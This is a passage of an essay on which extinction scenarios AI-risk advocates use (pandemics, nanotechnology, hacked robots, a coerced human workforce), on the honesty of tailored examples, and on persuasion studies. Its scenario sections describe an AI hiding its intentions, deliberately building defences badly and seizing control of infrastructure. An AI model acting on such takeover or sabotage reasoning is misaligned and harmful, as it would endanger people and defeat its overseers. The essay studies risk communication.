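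The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI does not need to hurry. Once people have lost control, they will probably never get it back, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out any plan. This answers the worry about isolated survivors well, but it makes losing control the decisive event and killing a later detail. It also assumes that the AI can keep itself running, or make people do it, for all that time.

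### Which repairs work

A commenter in the December 2023 discussion suggested a fix in which the AI keeps some people alive. The AI spreads a disease and controls a medicine that holds it off without curing it. It gives the medicine to a small workforce, chosen because they are unlikely to cause trouble, in return for maintaining its hardware and building the beginnings of a new industry. Everyone else dies. The commenter had tried this example on fewer than ten people. Logically, the fix works, because it uses human workers for step 3 and needs no new physics.

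It does change step 4. Humanity no longer dies all at once, the workers might rebel or sabotage the machines, and extinction now depends on the AI getting rid of them later. The AI also needs workers with the right skills, and AI Impacts thinks it would be much harder to win over everyone who has them, scattered around the world, than a small group the AI chose. How much this matters depends on how long the old chips last. If they fail after five to seven years, the workforce has to include chipmakers quite soon. If they last for decades with careful handling, as one forum writer expects, a few electricians and mechanics might be enough for a long while.

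Yudkowsky and Soares later used a similar device. In their 2025 book, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, Sable makes a virus that causes widespread cancer, and people then need AI-designed treatments to survive. They end up giving AI more computing power as their own numbers fall.

Another repair is for the AI to wait. The commenter who had proposed ten pandemics a month accepted that infrastructure mattered and offered several scenarios that deal with it. In one, the AI persuades people to build data centres and power supplies that nearly run themselves, or waits for them to do it anyway, before releasing the diseases. In another, it waits until capable robots are common and takes them over by hacking. In *AI 2027*, too, the factories and solar panels come before the disease. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* also deals with step 3, because its AIs build up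 their own resources.

If the AI waits while people build a robot economy, each step in the story follows from the last, and the technology is only a better version of what exists. But this story weakens the warning against delay, because people would spend years building the robot economy in public and could decide to stop. Seeing the robots might do them little good, since they would not see what the AI intended. Still, a speaker who tells this story can no longer say that the first sign of trouble will be everybody dropping dead. The story better supports a demand that people keep control of factories and power stations, or that they stop developing AI before it can run them.

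A different commenter suggested that existing robots might be enough if controlled by an AI a bit better at planning. Yudkowsky called this false, writing that one well-directed algae cell could rebuild after the world economy collapsed, but existing robots under a moderately smart AI could not. The commenter replied that most of the economy exists to feed, house and entertain people, so the AI would need only the small part that kept its chips running until it could build something better. The commenter also admitted not knowing how quickly the hardware wears out or how hard it is to keep a power grid going, the facts that would settle the matter.

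The next reply removed much of the disagreement by saying that a *superintelligence*, as opposed to a moderately smart AI, probably could use existing robots to rebuild. The commenter concluded that the two of them had expected the same thing all along. If the reply is right, the denial would apply only to weaker AIs, and a pandemic plus existing robots is a valid substitute after all, because step 1 already says that the AI is a superintelligence. A speaker still has to mention the robots, though, and a listener who finds nanotechnology incredible may not find it much easier to believe that a few thousand robot arms could restart civilisation.

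Yudkowsky was talking about the robots of 2023. As robots improve, step 3 depends less on speculative technology, and it won't need any if AI becomes self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. A robot that can do one factory job well is a long way from that. The relevant evidence is whether machines can run the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished chip, without human help.

In a separate forum argument, one participant imagined that everyone on Earth had died, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip with a solar panel and has two remote-controlled robots, which scavenge more chips and panels and build more robots. The other participant had expected the AI to fail within weeks as the power stations broke down, but agreed that it could rebuild, slowly and painfully, on realising that it didn't use the grid. They had disagreed mainly about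 how much computing power the AI would need. An AI that runs on one chip can get enough power from rooftop solar panels, while one that needs a whole data centre will be in serious trouble when the grid fails. Neither version involves nanotechnology, so a speaker who wants to avoid that subject can use this example, but has to say how much computing power the AI needs.

Offering several scenarios doesn't fix the argument if they all leave out step 3. One commenter proposed that if listeners think of a defence against pandemics, the speaker can follow up with other equally plausible scenarios. This answers anyone who thinks that beating one weapon makes them safe. The scenarios about data centres and robots are better because each also includes some account of who or what keeps the computers running. RAND's report says, in a passage that The Sociable quotes, that a capable attacker might use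 several methods together. Disease and nuclear war together might kill more people than disease alone, but the attacker would still need a way to repair power stations.

### How the example steers listeners towards a remedy

Yudkowsky also disliked the pandemic example because he worried it would make people think of "Hollywood movie plots" about defeating the disease and hunting down the AI's hidden base. He wanted them to hear that his story was a lower bound, and that in real life "you just fall over dead". The commenter who favoured the pandemic example understood the wish to avoid a reply like "as long as we keep an eye out for biohazards we're fine", but noted that nanomachines remind some people of films too.

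Something close to this happened in 2025, when Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worked out how to defend against the engineered diseases in the AI 2027 scenario. In *My response to AI 2027*, he guessed that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people at once to isolate could cut it by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thought would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Constant testing for unfamiliar viruses would make it hard for a disease to spread unnoticed. He conceded that a war fought with such diseases would still be extremely dangerous, but argued that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from attacking.

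Buterin acknowledged that his plan would fail if the AI already controlled every local security force, could hack all the defences at once, or could persuade people not to defend themselves. He still wanted to slow down the development of superintelligence, possibly through a treaty on advanced hardware, and he still supported alignment research. But he put much more weight on spreading defensive technology widely and on preventing any single AI from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky was right that a listener would start planning, but Buterin's plans included much of what AI safety advocates already wanted.

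The replies to Buterin soon moved on from disease. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, provided that a rival company with a well-aligned superintelligence did the preparing. He expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist, and thought that even a six-month lead would probably be too big to overcome. Abram Demski added that the AI would probably have a better method than any humans can think of, and that the AIs in charge could build the defences badly on purpose. Tom Davidson answered that deliberately bad work might give them away. He also thought a six-month lag would be fine, because both an AI takeover and new physical defences would take years to roll out.

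This exchange uncovered a premise missing from the five steps, that nobody else has an AI that is both trustworthy and about as powerful. The nanotechnology version needs this premise too, since a friendly superintelligence might have built defences against tiny machines in advance, but the premise is easier to overlook when everyone dies in one second. The disease version gave defenders time to act, so people had to ask who the defenders would be. The familiar example made the argument easier to examine here, an advantage that Yudkowsky's complaint about film plots leaves out.

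The table gives the remedy each example most readily suggests and how much warning a listener will probably expect. The entries are inferences from the stories.

| Example | Remedy it suggests | Warning it leads listeners to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Halting AI development, because later defences look hopeless | None |
| Pandemic | Biosecurity, such as cleaner air and testing for new viruses | Hours to weeks, if somebody is testing |
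| Cyberattack | Network security and manual backups | Almost none once it starts, though someone may find the intruder earlier |
| Hacked robots | Limits on robots and on who can control them remotely | Years while the robots spread, then very little |
| AI runs the economy, then kills | Halting development, or keeping people in charge of vital industries | Years, although the AI may hide its intentions |

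The example a writer chooses doesn't have to determine the remedy they propose. The group behind *AI 2027* wrote the ending that Buterin set out to beat, but its 2026 proposal centers on a joint system with China for regulating AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Vermeer's recommendations follow his mechanisms more closely. He suggests fewer nuclear weapons, limits on chemicals that heat the planet, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. He also rejects shutting AI down because people care about its benefits, so a more frightening weapon might not have changed his mind.

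To check whether an example misleads a listener, a speaker can imagine that the obvious remedy works perfectly. Suppose every building has clean air and every new virus is detected within hours. Someone who mainly feared a man-made plague would worry much less, but Yudkowsky would be nearly as worried as before, because he expects a superintelligence to find another way. A speaker who agrees with him can still use the pandemic example, but should add that stopping pandemics would not make a misaligned superintelligence safe to build.

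## Deciding whether a tailored example is honest

An advocate can warn about a pandemic without saying anything false, even if she never mentions that she expects something else. AI safety advocates argued in 2023 about whether this kind of silence is honest, though they were arguing about policy rather than how AI might kill people. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who had founded an AI company together, started the argument with the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused many colleagues of privately thinking that all progress towards AGI should stop while publicly supporting only what seemed politically possible. At the time that often meant "responsible scaling policies", in which an AI company commits to stricter safety measures as its models become more capable. They wrote that hiding your beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying",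 whatever your intent.

They thought the silence also did practical harm. So few people openly called for a halt that others kept telling the two of them they were a minority voice. Something similar could happen with kill mechanisms. If twenty advocates who expect nanotechnology all talk to the same civil servant about pandemics, he will conclude that the experts are afraid of pandemics, and a twenty-first advocate who tells him she expects nanotechnology will sound eccentric.

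The most popular reply objected to the word "lying". The commenter thought that hiding a belief can be misleading, and arguably dishonest, but that most people wouldn't call it a lie. They thought the essay would have been much better if it had said "mislead". Another reader found this pedantic, since everybody had understood the point. But the word matters, because accusing someone of lying normally implies that they meant to deceive. In a follow-up essay, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. He accepted that people can lie by accident under this definition.

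A commenter on the follow-up asked who is supposed to predict what the listener will conclude. It can't be the listener, because he would discount what he heard, and it can't always be the speaker if accidental lies count. But it is fair to expect a speaker who tailors her example to do this. She chose the pandemic because she had thought about how her listener would react, so she is in a good position to predict what else he will conclude.

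The first commenter also defended people who argue for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't conceal elsewhere that they would prefer $20. That seems right about policies, but it doesn't carry over well to examples. A $15 minimum wage may still do some good, and nobody hears the proposal as a claim that $15 is the best possible figure. But "The AI would use a pandemic" is a claim about what would happen, so a speaker who offers it as a second-best example is making a forecast they think is probably wrong.

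In the same debate, a commenter who had talked to people working on AI policy described something close to a tailored example. The commenter said that many of them argue for regulation by pointing to AI-designed bioweapons, although they worry more about AI taking over. The commenter didn't call this lying, because the policy workers do think bioweapons are a real danger and because people in politics leave a lot unsaid. It would become a lie if they implied, when asked directly about a takeover, that the risk was lower than they believe. This is a sensible minimum standard, but it protects only listeners who know what to ask, and somebody who has never heard of nanotechnology won't ask whether the speaker secretly expects it.

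### Lying and misleading

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), a set of slides for statisticians, the philosopher Jennifer Saul draws the usual distinction between lying and misleading. A liar knowingly says something false in order to deceive, while a person who deliberately misleads says something true in order to create a false belief. Saul's example of a lie is "I'm an expert on statistics". Her misleading version is that she has appeared on a United Nations statistics panel, which was true. By these definitions, most tailored examples are not lies, because an advocate who says that an AI could use a pandemic usually believes that it could.

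Saul, unlike many people, doesn't think it makes a moral difference whether someone deceives by lying or by saying something true but misleading. In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012), she discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he died shortly afterwards. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true, but it is hard to see what the woman gains from the true answer. In a short article, *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul concludes that outside a few special contexts, anyone who feels they have to deceive might as well lie. As Webber (2023) summarizes her reasoning, the two kinds of deception need not differ in their intention, their outcome or, to any significant extent, their means.

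Jonathan Webber had argued against her in an earlier article, *Liar!*, that lying and misleading damage trust differently. Once you catch someone lying, you can't rely on anything they say, but if you catch them misleading you, you can still believe their literal words. The difference is real, but it doesn't help an advocate much, because an advocate's listeners would have to examine every sentence for what it leaves out, and few would bother. Psychologists have also tested how people react when they discover that a true statement misled them.

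Leahy and Alfour probably picked the wrong word, but a better word wouldn't excuse their colleagues. The psychologists Huppert and Levine, whose work Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs, including by misleading people and dodging questions. For someone choosing an example, what her listener will believe afterwards matters more than whether she could defend each sentence.

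### What a listener hears in the choice of example

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant and as informative as the conversation needs, and they draw conclusions from that assumption, called *implicatures*. In Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. Nothing in the letter is false or even critical, but any reader will gather that the student is no good at philosophy.

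In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams describes a woman who tells you that someone has been opening your mail. You trust her, so you assume she means someone else, but she opened it herself. Williams thought that anyone who cares only about whether the words are true is making a fetish of assertion, because people rely on each other for much more than literal truth.

Newey's *Political Deception: Lowering the Bar* describes a real case of this kind. In 2003 the British Ministry of Defence drafted answers for press officers who would face questions about a government source. If asked whether the prime minister's office had been involved in an announcement, they were to say that the ministry had decided to issue a statement. Any reasonable person would take that as a no, but testimony to a later inquiry showed that a meeting chaired by the prime minister had authorised the disclosure.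 Newey proposes judging such cases by what a reasonable person would think the speaker was inviting the audience to believe, so a speaker can't defend a misleading answer by pointing to its literal meaning.

How a listener understands "It could use a pandemic" therefore depends on what he asked. If he asked "Could a computer program kill anyone at all?", he wanted to know what is possible, and the sentence answers him. If he asked "How would it kill us?", he wanted a forecast, and he will assume a pandemic is roughly what the speaker expects. Most people won't notice that by saying "could" she has answered an easier question than the one he asked, though she may feel the word keeps her answer honest.

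Grice pointed out that speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. For example, "It could use a pandemic, though that isn't what I'd bet on" keeps the literal claim about pandemics without giving a false impression of what the speaker thinks.

### Why reaching a true conclusion isn't enough

Newey also provides the best defence of leaving those words out. He thinks deception is illicit when the speaker's final aim is to produce a false belief. He says it would be too demanding to condemn someone for using a step she thinks false to lead her listener to a conclusion she thinks true, a practice Augustine called counter-deception. This view would seem to permit an advocate who believes that a misaligned AI would probably kill everyone to convince people of it by describing a pandemic she doesn't expect.

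People go on using the reasons they were given long after they have accepted the conclusion. Yudkowsky makes this point in *A Rational Argument*, an essay about political campaigning. He considers the argument that all rectangles are quadrilaterals, all squares are quadrilaterals, and therefore all squares are rectangles. Both premises and the conclusion are true, but the premises are not why squares are rectangles. Yudkowsky calls this a hypocritical syllogism and warns that the difference between the stated reasons and the real ones may affect how we revise our beliefs when new evidence arrives.

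The same thing would happen to a listener who fears AI only because of pandemics. Good defences against disease would reassure him too much, and he would also miss other news that should reassure him. If a chemist proved that nanotechnology is impossible, the advocate should reconsider her view, but her listener wouldn't know that the news was relevant to his. He holds a belief that she thinks is correct, but he can't revise it properly as the evidence changes. She may also be wrong, and he can't help her find out because she never showed him the reasoning that might be mistaken.

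### When a speaker may leave out her favourite reason

A speaker doesn't have to tell the listener everything. Philosophers and lawyers have studied how much judges and citizens must disclose, since both often have to justify decisions to people who don't share their views. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) imagines a judge who has two legal reasons for a ruling and thinks each is enough on its own. He prefers the first because it would extend the law in a direction he likes. His two colleagues agree with the ruling but think the first reason is bad law. He writes a unanimous opinion based entirely on the second and never mentions the first.

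Schwartzman thinks this judge is sincere because he says only what he believes. The judge is also candid if candour means giving enough information to avoid knowingly misleading people about the decision, but not if it means disclosing everything he considers relevant. Schwartzman thinks judges owe the public the first kind of candour. He thinks full disclosure is admirable in some cases but goes beyond their duty, and it may not even be possible.

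A person can also be sincere in this sense without being candid in either sense. Schwartzman repeats a story, which Williams also told, about Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he said, and rowed on. His answer was true, but it misled them. He had a very good excuse, since he was escaping persecution, but an advocate talking to a journalist doesn't have that excuse.

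The judge may leave out his favourite reason because he thinks the other one is *sufficient*. Likewise, an advocate may talk about pandemics and never mention nanotechnology, provided she thinks a pandemic is enough to support her conclusion. Yudkowsky objects that a pandemic leaves the AI without factories of its own. An advocate who accepts this objection and still relies on a pandemic alone would be offering a reason she thinks is inadequate, so the objection is about honesty as well as logic. Someone who has never noticed the problem, or who thinks ordinary robots solve it, can give the same example sincerely.

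Schwartzman requires judges to assert *only* reasons they think sufficient, since a judge might otherwise bury one good reason among others he doesn't believe. Advocates who list several mechanisms could use a looser version of this rule. Four weak mechanisms may add up to a strong case, but an advocate shouldn't include any she privately thinks would fail.

Schwartzman argues mainly that judges direct the force of the state, so the people subject to it are entitled to an explanation they can examine. An advocate giving a talk is different because she forces nobody to do anything. But Schwartzman also argues that nobody can check people's grounds unless they state their real ones, and this applies to her directly. She comes closer to a judge's position when she drafts a law or advises the person who will vote on it.

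### Arguing from what the listener believes

Sometimes a speaker wants to use a premise she doesn't accept. John Rawls allowed for this in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), an article about how citizens with different religions and philosophies can justify laws to each other. They can *declare* their own doctrines without expecting anyone to share them, or they can *reason from conjecture*, arguing from what they believe are the other person's basic views. For example, an atheist might try to show a Catholic that Catholic teaching supports freedom of religion. Rawls insisted that this must be "sincere and not manipulative". The atheist must explain what he is doing and "state that we do not assert the premises from which we argue".

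Rawls was writing about political principles, not weapons, but advocates can use the same form. One might say, "You think nanotechnology is nonsense. I don't, but let's assume you're right. You already accept that a new disease could kill millions of people and that AI is getting good at biology, so you should still be worried." The listener learns what the speaker thinks, what she is assuming for the sake of argument, and why. The example is still familiar to him, and nobody needs to be embarrassed if nanotechnology comes up later.

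Some philosophers suspect that even open conjecture is insincere. Schwartzman defends it in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, where he also considers whether people have the authority to say what follows from views they don't hold. Advocates should take that worry seriously, because someone who has spent ten years thinking about superintelligence and a weekend reading about viruses may explain poorly to a virologist what a virus could do. Her argument could be honest and still be worse than the one she believes.

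Disclosure doesn't solve every problem either. Several political philosophers have argued that officials can offer citizens reasons the citizens cannot assess, as long as the officials are honest about what they themselves believe. Wong rejects this in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, and the timing of an advocate's disclosure shows why he has a point. If an advocate spends forty minutes frightening an audience with a pandemic and mentions only in the last minute that she doesn't really expect it, she has told them the truth, but most of them will still go home frightened of a pandemic.

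### Three questions

An advocate who is considering a tailored example can ask herself:

1. What will this listener conclude about my own reasons?
2. Is that true?
3. Would the argument survive if I told him how I chose the example?

The first question comes from Grice and the second from Saul, who showed that a speaker gains little by making each sentence true. The third is Rawls's requirement turned into a thought experiment, so that a speaker can use it even without time to explain herself.

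The third question needs care, because a listener can reject an argument for bad reasons. Suppose an advocate admits that she expects nanotechnology, and her listener stops listening because the word sets off the "crackpot alarm" that leplen described. His reaction doesn't prove that her argument about pandemics was dishonest. The question should be whether a fair-minded listener would have good reason to think less of the argument, which depends on how much he is relying on her judgement. If he can check her argument himself, her opinion of nanotechnology is mostly irrelevant. But if he is taking her word for it that experts are worried, her real expectations are part of the evidence about whether to trust her, and she is hiding them because she thinks they would count against her.

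### One speaker, four sentences

Suppose an advocate thinks a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance it would use nanotechnology, a 10 per cent chance it would use a disease, and a 30 per cent chance it would use something she can't name. A listener new to the subject asks her how it would happen.

She says, "It could use a pandemic," and he wrongly concludes that she expects something close to a pandemic. If she explained that she had picked this example because her real answer sounds incredible, he would have no reason to doubt the modest claim that software could do terrible physical harm by ordinary means, but he would have good reason to doubt that she had told him how everyone would die. So her sentence is honest as an answer to "could it?" but misleading as an answer to "how would it?", and the few extra words mentioned earlier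 would easily fix it.

She could say, **"Suppose nanotechnology is impossible; a pandemic would still serve."** The word "suppose" tells him that she is granting something she may not believe, so she has nothing more to disclose about how she chose the example. But she still has to believe that a pandemic would serve, and he may misunderstand how well she thinks it would. Perhaps she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but would lower that to 50 per cent if she learned that nanotechnology was impossible. The pandemic then serves up to a point, but he will probably assume that her confidence has hardly changed. "Even then I'd call it about even" would be more accurate and still alarming enough.

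If she says **"My main worry is a pandemic"**, she is making a false claim about her own state of mind, not just choosing an example. If she means him to believe it, she is lying by Saul's definition. Her argument also wouldn't work if she disclosed the truth, because she would have to take the sentence back. "I worry about pandemics" is true, but if he has just asked what worries her most, he will draw the same false conclusion. By Saul's reasoning, misleading him this way is no better than lying.

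Her last attempt, "We can all agree terrorists with AI are dangerous", is true, and she believes it. "We can all agree" presents the claim as common ground and not as her chief concern, so he may not conclude anything false from it alone. But she has switched to a different danger, so her honesty now depends on what she asks for next. If she asks for tighter security around powerful AI models, which she thinks would help against both terrorists and a misaligned AI, she is like the judge with two sufficient reasons. She could say, "This isn't my main reason, but it's a good one," and lose nothing. If she asks for a worldwide halt to AI development, which she wants only because of misaligned AI, he will assume that terrorists are her reason. He would be entitled to feel cheated when he found out, and this objection is separate from Nate Soares's case against leading with lesser dangers.

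### Naming nanotechnology can mislead too

An advocate can still mislead people when she names the exotic mechanism. Suppose the earlier speaker, who puts only 15 per cent on nanotechnology, says, "It will build tiny machines and kill us all at once." Her listener will take this as a forecast, when it is only her best guess and she expects it to be wrong. If she explained that she chose nanotechnology because it is the best-studied example, she would give her listener reason to doubt the forecast, though not a claim that such an attack is possible.

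Even nanotechnology can be the tailored example. An audience that grew up reading Drexler will find it familiar and readily accept it, so a speaker who expects something dull, such as AI slowly taking over the economy, may be tempted to leave that out. The three questions apply in the same way whichever mechanism the audience prefers.

An overconfident speaker can still be sincere. She may be certain about nanotechnology without good reason, but sincerity requires only that her words match her beliefs. Saul has a third category, *negligent falsehood*, for false statements by people who should have taken more care. Alfour is harsher in *On Lies and Liars*. He once worked with someone who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row, promising each time that the next one was certain. Alfour calls the fifth promise a lie, though he admits that this is unusual and that most people would say "bullshit".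 An advocate whose predictions about nanotechnology have repeatedly failed needn't accept either word, but she should mention that record before making another prediction.

### Every explanation leaves something out

An advocate might object that this standard would condemn all ordinary conversation, since everyone who explains something chooses which parts to mention. One forum commenter pointed out that he takes iron tablets once a week, that people he meets presumably assume he doesn't, and that nobody would call him a liar for not correcting them. Commenters on *On Lies and Liars* asked whether presidents lie by not describing their newest weapons, and whether Alfour would list the political opinions that would get him into the most trouble.

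These are good objections to Alfour's definition, but they are much weaker against the three questions, which only concern the reasons a speaker appears to be giving for a particular claim. The absence of iron tablets, for example, hasn't persuaded anyone of anything. The commenter who brought up presidents also had a harder problem. They knew confidential things through work that affected many of their other opinions, and they didn't see what they could honestly say when someone asked for those opinions. People in that position can keep the information to themselves and say that they have reasons they can't share, but they shouldn't offer some other reason and let listeners think it is what convinced them.

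Different settings also have different rules. Howard and Laskowski (2026), in *Honesty and Bad Faith*, argue that being honest means pursuing an activity according to the rules you are entrusted to follow. A novelist can have humanity die out in any way she likes. A teacher can start with a simplified model, because students expect to hear about the complications later. A parliamentary committee expects an expert witness to say what she thinks is most likely, and to tell them if she is doing something else. The same description of a pandemic could be honest coming from the novelist or the teacher but misleading coming from the witness.

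Honesty is harder to judge when an advocate speaks to several audiences. If she tells doctors about diseases and engineers about hacked power stations, she may just be talking to people about what they understand. But Alfour warns against people who say different things to different listeners, each of whom believes they are hearing the truth. The philosopher Jonathan Quong would let her use different arguments only if she reasonably believes that each audience is justified in accepting the one she gives it. She therefore couldn't give engineers a scenario that she thinks a better-informed engineer would dismiss. Others are more permissive. Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, defends justifying a law to different citizens by different reasons, and Zoffoli, in *The Role of Public Reason's Principle of Sincerity*, thinks that philosophers have made too much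 of sincerity. The advocate can check herself by imagining the doctors and engineers in the same room. If she would be happy to give both talks there, she is probably only adapting her explanation.

Selecting an example is dishonest when it persuades listeners only because they don't know how it was selected. Suppose an advocate asks experts about ten ways AI could kill people, and they convince her that nine would fail. She then gives talks about the tenth. She believes it could happen, may even consider it the most likely of the ten, and everything she says about it is true. But her listeners will assume she picked it from many examples that would have worked just as well. They would think differently about the danger if they knew she had considered nine others and concluded that they would fail.

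## How audiences respond

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tells some people a nanotechnology story and others a pandemic story, then compares how many believe each. Advocates who are sure that familiar examples work better, or that plain speaking does, rely on less direct evidence: experiments on other kinds of AI warning, polls about AI in general, and many anecdotes from their own conversations.

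### Experiments on AI warnings

The biggest experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three experiments with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned people to read five short news items about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real stories in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not style.

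The catastrophe items raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, but people saw only five headlines. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

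The researchers found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of significance after correction, but the third experiment didn't reproduce this. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that extinction talk could still divert funding or regulators' attention, which an experiment on individual readers can't detect. Still, the experiments give little support to an advocate who sticks to lesser dangers for fear that extinction talk will make people care less about them. They can't help her choose between nanotechnology and a pandemic as an example, because they varied the kind of risk and not the way AI might kill people. They also didn't vary how much detail people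 read or measure whether people trusted the writer.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 815 American adults to test whether the wording of AI descriptions affects opinions. Most participants read about language models or recommendation systems, described either in human terms ("how they think") or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. A separate group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

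The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. These numbers measure the strength of the evidence, not how much people's views changed. The result was inconclusive for the belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is probably the one an advocate most wants to change.

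The safety-testing result is also less reliable than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and they compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers. If the second set of questions tended to produce gloomier answers, opinions would appear to shift even if the reading had no effect. The result about society is more reliable because people answered the same question both times.

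One small experiment came close to including nanotechnology. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts: computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning about other technologies, including nanotechnology; or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction.

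The readings barely changed anyone's opinions, and Field found no significant differences between them. But only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per reading, so the study could reliably have detected only a very large difference. The experts rated Russell's piece the most convincing. One expert complained that their reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". That is one person's comment, but advocates who plan to tell engineers a story might consider it.

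### Which kinds of story move people

Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes an informal poll that she and Nathan Young, both of AI Impacts, ran in 2024 to compare ten arguments for AI risk. They asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or something close to it, showed them one argument, and asked again. In the main round of about 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

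The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including AI as a second intelligent species, came next. This gives some support to advocates who prefer familiar dangers. But only about 45 people saw each of the eleven versions, and the top arguments differed from the others in which danger they described as well as in how familiar it was. An advocate who switched from misaligned AI to "catastrophic tools" because of this poll would be warning about a different danger.

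The eleventh version was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Likewise, listeners who call an advocate's pandemic example "compelling" may only have found it clear, or agreed with every sentence in it, without becoming any more worried about extinction.

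The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the poll suggested that this was because the argument implied experts put the risk at about 5 per cent, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24 per cent. An argument can lower people's estimates just by including a number lower than their own. When an earlier version of the poll listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. Both results suggest that a kill mechanism that works in a speech might do much worse in a debate.

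In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported an older test of four essays on AI risk and an unrelated control essay. The AI essays were more persuasive than the control, but the differences between the four weren't significant. Readers were already fairly convinced that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity, and their average rating of that claim rose only from 6.8 to 7.1. They were more doubtful that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year, which they rated 4.8 before reading and 5.2 after. For readers like these, a more convincing example of a weapon would have supported a claim they already largely accepted.

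Believing a warning is different from acting on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of fifteen rounds, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about existential risk came last.

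This method only ranks messages against each other. Existential risk would rank last even if every message had moved people a great deal, as long as the others had moved them more. Job loss and harm to children are also different dangers from extinction, so an advocate can't learn from the ranking how to make extinction believable. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist, did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. A researcher who tests a single pandemic story may therefore learn more about that story than about pandemic warnings in general.

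To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people push away reminders of death, and that nobody has any experience resembling "being disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines". The second reason supports choosing a familiar mechanism, but the study didn't include a nanomachine message to test it. The first would count against every lethal mechanism equally. It also fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that participants became slightly more concerned about catastrophe after reading about it.

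### Before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book and the physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him in a longer conversation. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

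The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, by about 12 points on average, and none of them moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the argument, but the result is consistent with the worry that an example can persuade newcomers but not people who know more.

The survey had no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About half of the roughly 180 people there aren't in the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after hearing the talk. The survey is still decent evidence that blunt talk of extinction doesn't put off an interested audience. Everyone heard the same talk, so we can't tell whether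 a different mechanism would have worked better.

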